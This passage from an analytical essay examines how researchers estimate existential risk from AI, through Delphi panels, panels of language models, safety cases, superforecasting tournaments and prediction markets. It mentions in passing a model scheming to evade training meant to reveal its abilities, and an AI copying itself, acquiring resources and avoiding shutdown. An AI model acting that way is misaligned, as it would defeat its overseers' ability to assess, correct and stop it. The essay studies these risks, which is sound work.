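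The most interesting result of a Delphi study would be how the estimates changed between rounds. The paper mainly reports the pooled estimates and does not trace those changes, though the team has published its data. Earlier answers were pre-filled in later rounds, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option. A small change would therefore not necessarily mean that participants had considered the arguments and rejected them.

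Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds, experts still differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophe, especially where there were no past cases to go by. In the comments on AI systems with conflicting goals, some participants expected such systems to mount sustained attacks on infrastructure, while others denied that AI has goals at all. More rounds probably wouldn't resolve a disagreement like that. The paper reports consensus mostly on who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

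The comments helped identify a badly posed question. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale covered harm to people and institutions. Participants' explanations showed that they had understood the question in different ways, which would not have been clear from their numerical answers alone. The team therefore left those answers out of its main charts.

### Language models as panellists

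Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz assign different professional roles to several copies of one model. Their cybersecurity panel has five members, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy acts as the facilitator.

They first tested the approach on questions with known answers, using published success rates for various AI agents on three collections of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers hid one result, gave the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing number. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. Predicting the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

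These results are good, but they come from a single round in which the panellists never saw one another's answers. They show that the models can estimate this kind of number, but not that the Delphi procedure improves the estimates. The task was also mostly to place one agent among similar ones. On one of the three test sets, the estimates were least accurate when the missing agent had outperformed every agent the panel knew about. A forecast about superintelligence would require extrapolating much further beyond the known cases.

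The researchers then repeated three studies of human experts, using two rounds. In the first study, two human panels had estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with AI help. Their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the human panel with the higher estimates, and Opus's was almost 13 points away from it. Matching one human panel is not very strong evidence of accuracy when another gives such different answers.

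The second study used the ransomware questions that SaferAI had put to nine experts. The model panels came close to the human medians on most probabilities but not on open-ended counts. One question was how many criminal groups would be active if they had very capable AI, starting from a baseline of 10. The median answer was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus.

In the third, on sea-level rise, the two model panels agreed with each other about 2050 but not about 2300. For 2050 under strong warming, both put the contribution from melting ice sheets at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, Opus's estimate was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and much closer to the humans'. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right about 2050, since they were probably trained on much of the same text.

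Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence still, because assigning a model the role of a malware analyst evidently doesn't give it a malware analyst's separate experience. In the first round of the ransomware questions, answers from the same model in different roles differed by only 2.4 points on average, while answers from the two models in the same role differed by 4.8 points. After the panellists received the facilitator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

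If the errors of any two copies of a model have a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula for shared errors makes five copies worth about 1.09 independent opinions and 50 copies about 1.11. Adding models from different developers should help more than adding copies, though probably less than adding people who have worked on different problems.

One clear advantage of model panels is that researchers can rerun them. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 for victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. The question did not specify whether to include victims who pay nothing. Most of the model panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human experts had used $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and reran the panel. Every panellist then started close to $550,000.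 Reconvening nine human experts for this would have been much harder.

### Using model panels in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system might want to know how much confidence to place in each part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate that confidence as probabilities, using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies played 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points.

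The researchers tested the panel on 100 resolved Metaculus questions about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though they often had months of extra news. Its probabilities were also less extreme. Good calibration doesn't establish that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since a person who says 30% every morning is well calibrated if the event happens on 30% of days.

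The panel then assessed eight possible flaws in a safety case for cyber misuse. It gave 67% to the concern that developers have incentives not to shut down a dangerous system, and 19% to the concern that a model might scheme to evade the training meant to reveal its abilities. The other six were between 62% and 73%. Over ten runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues consider this consistency a strength of the method, and it does make the results easier to reproduce. But ten runs of the same model will repeat any mistake the model tends to make.

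A small part of the safety case had seven components that all had to hold. If they are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.3% for the chance that all seven hold to reach 95% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the true probability of each is 95%, that chance is only about 70%. A panel whose typical error is about five percentage points, like those in the test by Lorenz and Fritz, could hardly distinguish 99.3% from 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such high confidence in claims about the future. They found the process more useful for exposing weak points in the argument, a use that doesn't depend on accurate probabilities.

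### Learning and conformity

When a panel's answers move closer together, its members may have learned from one another or merely given way to the majority. Suppose five people estimate a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 63%, and the facilitator tells them that the mean is 20%. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the new answers are 11%, 12.5%, 15%, 20% and 41.5%. The mean is unchanged, the spread has halved, and the median has risen from 10% to 15%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

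By contrast, the two researchers who exchanged facts both moved from 25% to 50%, outside the range of their original answers. People who only drift towards one another stay within that range, so a shift beyond it suggests that arguments had some effect. That effect is not necessarily good, because people who already lean the same way can talk each other into a more extreme view.

The ransom question produced an example of conformity. One Opus panellist had read the question as the researchers intended and answered $575,000. The facilitator reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's answer was much higher. The panellist then cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one member with the intended reading kept its answer and explained why the others might be lower. Both panels had circulated reasons as well as numbers, so sharing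 written reasons doesn't by itself prevent conformity.

Human experts' answers also converged in the original ransomware study, where a measure of their spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. Fewer than 1% of the experts' written explanations mentioned the group's answers, compared with about half of the models' explanations. That half must include nearly every explanation written after the models received the summary. The experts' explanations don't show whether they changed their minds because of the discussion or moved towards the average without saying so.

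Researchers could learn more about why panellists converge by showing some only the group's numbers and others only its reasons. If the numbers alone produced as much convergence, conformity would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also use questions with known answers to see whether the second round was more accurate than the first. A more accurate second round on cybercrime would be encouraging for a panel on extinction, but, as with Cooke's seed questions, skill on one topic may not carry over to the other.

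Until somebody does such tests, a narrow spread in the last round is a poor measure of how certain a panel should be. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between different models. Human panels should also publish their first-round answers beside the final ones, along with the arguments that people said changed their minds. Beard and colleagues cite studies in which giving extra weight to outlying opinions beat simple averaging, so a panel that persuades its outliers to move toward the group's view may lose some of its best information.

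## Superforecasting

Researchers choose superforecasters for their accuracy on questions that have already resolved, regardless of occupation, whereas they choose Delphi panelists for their knowledge. Superforecasters have an impressive record, but nearly all of it concerns events within a year or two of the forecast, and estimates of existential risk often run to 2100.

### The Good Judgment Project

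From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Topics included the East China Sea and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers and won.

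Volunteers could revise their answers while a question stayed open, and their scores covered every day of that period. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 50% for ten days and 90% from then on gets an average Brier score of 0.034. One who takes 50 days to make the same change gets 0.13. The tournament therefore rewarded people for reacting quickly to news as well as for forecasting far ahead.

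The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to find out what made forecasts better. Training, teamwork and selection all improved accuracy. Training in probability taught some volunteers to correct common biases, start from a reference class and average several estimates. Some worked in teams, where they shared information and discussed their reasons. After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters. Luck must have helped some of them into the top 2%, but as a group they stayed ahead in later years.

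The project then combined the individual forecasts. Its best algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, which statisticians call extremising. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power:

extremised odds = (average odds)^*a*, with *a* greater than 1

Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns a different fact that is three times as likely to be true if the event is coming. Both now say 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone who knew both facts would say 90%, and the formula gives the same answer if *a* is 2.

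*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most dramatic events don't happen within a few months, so someone who always answered "probably not" might also do well. More impressively, the algorithms outperformed the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone on the same questions by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

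### Why the record may not extend to 2100

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting tournaments famous, calls such tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. This is because accuracy feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

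The most obvious difficulty is the time horizon. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with horizons of up to about two years, where much of the skill lies in following the news. That skill helps less with a forecast for 2100, which depends more on general beliefs about how fast the world changes. The tournament didn't test those beliefs directly.

Forecasts also tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. He and his colleagues later gave long-range forecasting a fairer test by scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about how slow-moving subjects would develop over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Some long-range skill therefore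 seems to exist, at least on slow-moving subjects that specialists understand, but AI is changing quickly.

Evidence on how superforecasters compare with experts over long periods is scarcer still. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy finds little and thinks it slightly favours superforecasters. He cites a project in which Gary Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their answers add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and the upper ends of their ranges to 5.4. Clancy counts this as evidence against relying on experts, but a single decade is a weak test. If 2.75 was the correct expectation and attacks were independent, there would still have been a 6% chance of a decade without any.

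Very small probabilities are a separate problem, and one that Brier scores do little to correct. If the true probability of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, then

expected Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same for everyone, and the first is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The penalty is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by answering honestly. But a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% loses only 0.000081 on average, while one who says 60% when the truth is 70% loses 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A person could therefore become a superforecaster without learning to tell one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand. This weakness could also take many questions to detect. If someone kept saying 0.1% about events with a true probability of 1%, the rule of three implies about a 5% chance that none of the events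 would happen in 300 such questions.

Extremising can make forecasts of rare events worse. It pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is the right direction only if people started near 50%. The two researchers in the earlier example started at 10%, and each said 25% when their combined knowledge justified 50%. The formula with *a* = 2 turns that 25% back into 10%.

The answer format adds to the difficulty. In the XPT team's test on the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The odds group also saw examples of rare events, so the test can't show which change mattered more. Even a much weaker effect among superforecasters could be as large as the whole gap between their estimates and the experts'. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*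 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Tournament forecasters learn from their mistakes because questions resolve while they still remember their reasoning. People who estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 get no such feedback, and their reputations won't suffer if their estimates are poor.

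Beard and colleagues rated weighted aggregation, which includes superforecasting, poorly, yet they recommended that researchers on existential risk use superforecasting practices more widely. These positions are compatible because the Good Judgment Project combined weighting with other practices. Weighting people by their record makes sense only if the record is relevant to the question. Training people in probability and having them compare reasons belong to enhanced solicitation, which the review rated higher. The evidence that these practices work also comes from short-term questions, but a habit such as checking that one's probability of an event by 2050 is no lower than by 2030 should help over any period.

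### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, 169 superforecasters and experts worked on these questions from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and then in mixed teams. They also considered another team's reasoning before settling on their final answers.

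The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so it offered bonuses for persuasive written explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast, a technique called reciprocal scoring. It also asked shorter-range questions so that it could later compare participants' accuracy with their views on extinction.

These are the median forecasts for 2100. "Experts" means the AI experts in the first two rows and the experts in general in the last two.

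| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from AI, but these are the totals for all causes.

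The groups disagreed most about AI. Their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of about eight, and those for a global catastrophe by a factor of nearly six. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, as a rough guide, that the experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and the superforecasters a little under a fifth. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone.

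The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe (4%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later, which can explain some of the difference between their extinction estimate and the other group's higher one. In a follow-up survey, they more than quadrupled their probability of extinction when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, but only to 1%.

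### Four months of argument

Participants had months to talk and could earn money by being persuasive, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

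The second finding does suggest a bias, but the first also fits other explanations. Someone who believes that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable than people, and very dangerous afterwards, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters didn't change their minds either, and a forecaster who assumes that the world changes slowly can seek confirmation just as easily.

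Some of the failure may have come from the format. Participants had 59 main questions to discuss, mostly through written comments, and some waited more than a week for a reply. One superforecaster thought the discussions had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks and wished they had focused on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. He found that many other superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants recalled careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

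The samples also differed in ways unrelated to forecasting skill. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long promoted concern about AI risk. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually interested in extinction. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. This could have drawn people with no firm view towards 5%, though the superforecasters read the same material and ended far below that.

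None of this shows which group was closer to the truth. A biased sample of experts might still be right, but the 3% doesn't necessarily reflect the opinion of AI experts in general.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The last row refers to AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

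| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters were too cautious then as well, and the actual results on the MATH benchmark fell at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible.

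Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. This overstates the evidence because the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all the scores together. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. That is still much stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would provide, which would favour one group over the other by only 1.03 to 1.

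The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both language models and green technology, but their caution was better justified in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines for removing carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

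Over all the resolved questions, the errors roughly cancelled out. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

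The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the superforecasters didn't beat the rules, and their usual claim to authority is that their judgment beats simple alternatives.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on risk. For each long-range risk it examined, the correlation between short-range accuracy and the risk estimate was close to zero. The forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions therefore gives us little reason to favor either the low or the high estimates.

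This is a weaker finding than it may seem, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Random error in a measurement shrinks any correlation with it:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and chance could easily hide part of that. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, which reduces the variation in skill. So the check does not show that short-range skill is irrelevant to judging existential risk, though it does remove what would have been the best evidence of its relevance.

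More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The early results were more likely to count against forecasters who expected slow progress than against those who expected fast progress, because fast progress can prove the first group wrong as soon as it happens, while a forecast of fast progress by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030.

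### Sceptics and worriers

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the tournament as an attempt to combine two kinds of knowledge, which had failed to produce agreement. He suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them.

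The institute had by then tried a version focused on AI risk alone. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it, and had them work on the subject for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

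The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A rich world in which people had permanently lost control to AI would not count.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
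|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's move from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One, suggested by Alexander, was that people had not engaged seriously with the other side or understood it. The study provides moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger sees no reason to expect agreement even after 1,000 hours. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because people can understand an argument in outline without having tested every step, but lack of time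 no longer looks like the main problem.

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon, in which case waiting would show who was right. Participants therefore searched for *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of this, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

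It follows that *not* seeing such a result would hardly affect them. Their current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics were thus 99% confident that their opinion would be nearly the same in 2030. The concerned group would find the absence of dangerous abilities more reassuring, because AI would have progressed for years without developing them. Across both groups, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

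Among the other cruxes, those most informative to the concerned participants were mainly about progress in alignment research and whether major powers would go to war, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Neither group learned much from forecasts of AI's economic effects or of most of its capabilities, although people often argue about these. This also limits what the benchmark results can settle, because a sceptic can accept that the experts were right about AI improving quickly and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

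Much of the disagreement concerned the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, but they differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%.

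Karger reads this as a disagreement largely about timing. Timing is only part of it, because the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe. Either the sceptics expected nearly all the danger to come after 2100, or they assigned most of their 30% to outcomes short of extinction and collapse. We can't determine from the two medians how much each contributed.

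The remaining explanation was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be extremely hard, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated first. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks, which also suggests that the difference extends beyond opinions about AI. One of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds.

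### How much weight a track record deserves

Superforecasting seems a poor fit for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Nobody has shown that skill at forecasting one or two years ahead carries over to that question, and superforecasters' estimates are so low that ordinary scoring hardly rewards accuracy. But the same objections apply to AI experts, who have no long-range record either and usually no measured short-range one. For a government that has to ask somebody, superforecasting is therefore no worse a fit than other kinds of human judgment.

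Clancy went further and argued in 2023 that the superforecasters were more likely to be right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives three reasons: participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, people with high estimates showed signs of pessimism, and the limited evidence on track records slightly favoured superforecasters. The resolved XPT questions have since weakened the argument from track records, as the two groups did equally well overall and the experts did better on AI. The result about predicting other people's forecasts is hard to interpret, because that skill differs from predicting events. The signs of pessimism deserve some weight, but the superforecasters were biased too, in that they underestimated AI.

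Not all good forecasters give low numbers. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent competition record, had given higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster in the tournament. Good Judgment's panel on Carlsmith's premises had settled on 1% for a broader kind of catastrophe by 2070.

Weighting the XPT's two groups equally gives a 1.7% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the mean of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 on the basis of the AI benchmark results raises the figure to 2.3%, while weighting the superforecasters 3 to 1 for their longer record lowers it to 1.0%. The dispute over who forecasts better therefore changes the estimate by a little more than a factor of two, provided that neither group is ignored.

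The groups in the adversarial collaboration were much further apart, so mixing their forecasts has a stronger effect. Trusting both groups equally gives a combined risk of existential catastrophe of about 10%. To get it below 1%, a person would have to trust the sceptics over the concerned group by more than 20 to 1, and neither group's record comes close to justifying that.

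## Prediction markets

A prediction market weights forecasters by how much money they stake, so nobody has to decide how far to trust each one. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 20 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 30% values the contract at 30 cents and buys, expecting to make 10 cents, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the probability is 10% sells. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and observers read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%.

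If traders stake money to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. One trader with $900 who puts the probability at 10% and another with $100 who puts it at 50% would produce a price of 14 cents. People who are often right get richer and have more influence on later prices, so a market weights its participants by their record without needing seed questions. Beard and colleagues mention a market on whether physicists at CERN would find the Higgs boson as a success in very uncertain conditions.

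### Why the price ignores the risk of extinction

Traders who bet on whether the Higgs boson would be found could spend their winnings whatever the result. The table compares two contracts about human extinction within ten years with a government bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $1 on the same date.

| | If humanity survives | If humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction contract | Pays nothing | Pays $1, but nobody can collect it |
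| Survival contract | Pays $1 | Pays nothing |
| Bond | Pays $1 | Pays nobody |

The survival contract and the bond are equally useful to their owner in both columns, so a self-interested trader should pay the same for either. If the real interest rate (the rate above inflation) is *r* and the wait is *T* years, that price is

price = 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*

At 2% interest, the ten-year survival contract is worth 82 cents. A trader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% would both buy whichever was cheaper, the contract or the bond. The 82-cent price therefore comes entirely from the interest rate, though reading it as a probability of survival would imply an 18% chance of extinction. For the same reason, a contract on survival to 2100 would cost about 23 cents, which would seem to imply a 77% chance of extinction.

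The extinction contract is worth nothing to a self-interested buyer, however high the risk. A speculator might hope to resell it at a profit once other people become more worried, but the next buyer would face the same problem. There might be no trading at all, because an exchange needs $1 from the two buyers together to issue one contract of each kind, and here it could raise at most 82 cents. If the exchange paid interest on deposits, the survival contract could rise to $1, leaving the extinction contract at zero. People might still buy extinction contracts to make a point or as a joke, but the price would then reflect their enthusiasm for doing so rather than the risk of extinction.

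Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this result. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors believe about the worlds in which money still has value. Since survival is certain in those worlds, the survival contract always has the same price as the bond.

The problem is less severe for a global catastrophe, because the survivors could collect. But the price would also depend on how useful money would be afterwards. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If a dollar would then be worth a fifth as much to its owner as in normal times, the contract should trade at about 2% of the bond's price. If a dollar would be worth five times as much, it should trade at 36%.

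Beard and colleagues mention a proposal to trade something that would keep its value in a disaster, such as places in survival shelters. The price of a place would reflect both the chance of a disaster and the chance that the shelter works. It couldn't reflect the chance of a catastrophe that nobody in a shelter would survive, which is what people who expect extinction from AI worry about.

### Long waits and extreme prices

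Even when traders can collect their winnings, a long wait can distort prices. Suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2036, but contracts on it trade at 15 cents. Betting against the catastrophe costs 85 cents and has a 99% chance of returning $1. At 2% annual interest, that return is worth only 81 cents today, so nobody has a financial reason to correct the price. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, cited by Beard and colleagues, found that market prices are fairly well calibrated shortly before a contract expires but significantly biased for distant events. Beard and colleagues suggest that a philanthropist could reduce the problem by compensating traders for inflation and lost investment returns.

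Prices near zero are also imprecise. If the smallest price an exchange allows is 1 cent, a risk of 0.1% looks the same as a risk of 1%, and traders couldn't express the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI. A trader who notices that the price is too high can make at most 1 cent for every 99 cents staked, and a small fee would wipe out the gain. In a market with few traders, errors can also last because people with little information assume that the existing price reflects somebody else's knowledge.

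### Metaculus and play-money markets

Metaculus users enter probabilities, which the site combines, and do not trade with each other, although Beard and colleagues class it as a prediction market. Manifold users trade contracts, but with play money. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that the usual argument for trusting market prices, that anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it, does not apply to either site.

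Both sites give users little incentive to forecast extinction accurately. Users can enjoy their points or play money only if humanity survives, so those who want these rewards do best by always predicting survival. Metaculus therefore asks people to answer its main extinction question "in good faith". That question, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), closes in January 2100 (Beard and colleagues incorrectly give 2030), so few of its present forecasters will live to see their scores. Because the incentives are so weak, its results are best read as a survey of volunteers.

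That question covers extinction from any cause. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* is closer to a question about AI, though AI need not be the cause. On Manifold, the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists two markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. The figures are as of the dates shown.

| Event | Site | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
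| Human extinction before 2100 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 1% |
| World population falls by at least 10% within five years, before 2100 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 33% |
| Humans extinct five years after artificial general intelligence | Metaculus | October 2024 | Median 1%, mean 13.2% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold | September 2024 | 7% |
| The same, but the market resolves "N/A" in 2027 | Manifold | September 2024 | 12% |

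Manifold's 7% for extinction before 2030 contradicts Metaculus' 1% for extinction before 2100, since the later period includes the earlier one. The two figures are a year apart, but Metaculus' figure has hardly changed over a much longer period. The median was 1% in July 2019, and Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* showed 1% again in January 2025, with a range of 0.1% to 8%.

The two Manifold markets also disagree, although they cover practically the same event. A market that resolves "N/A" returns everyone's stakes, so people who bet on survival in the second market can't profit by waiting to be proved right. That may be why its price was higher. Thin trading could also explain the gap.

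The 33% for a fall in population is well above the XPT medians for a global catastrophe, which were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The Metaculus question on artificial general intelligence had only 70 forecasters. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), forecasters estimate when the last person would die. The median in January 2025 was 2046, but because the question assumes extinction, this doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

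### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist can benefit from a bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. The bet therefore covers something close to extinction, but not a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

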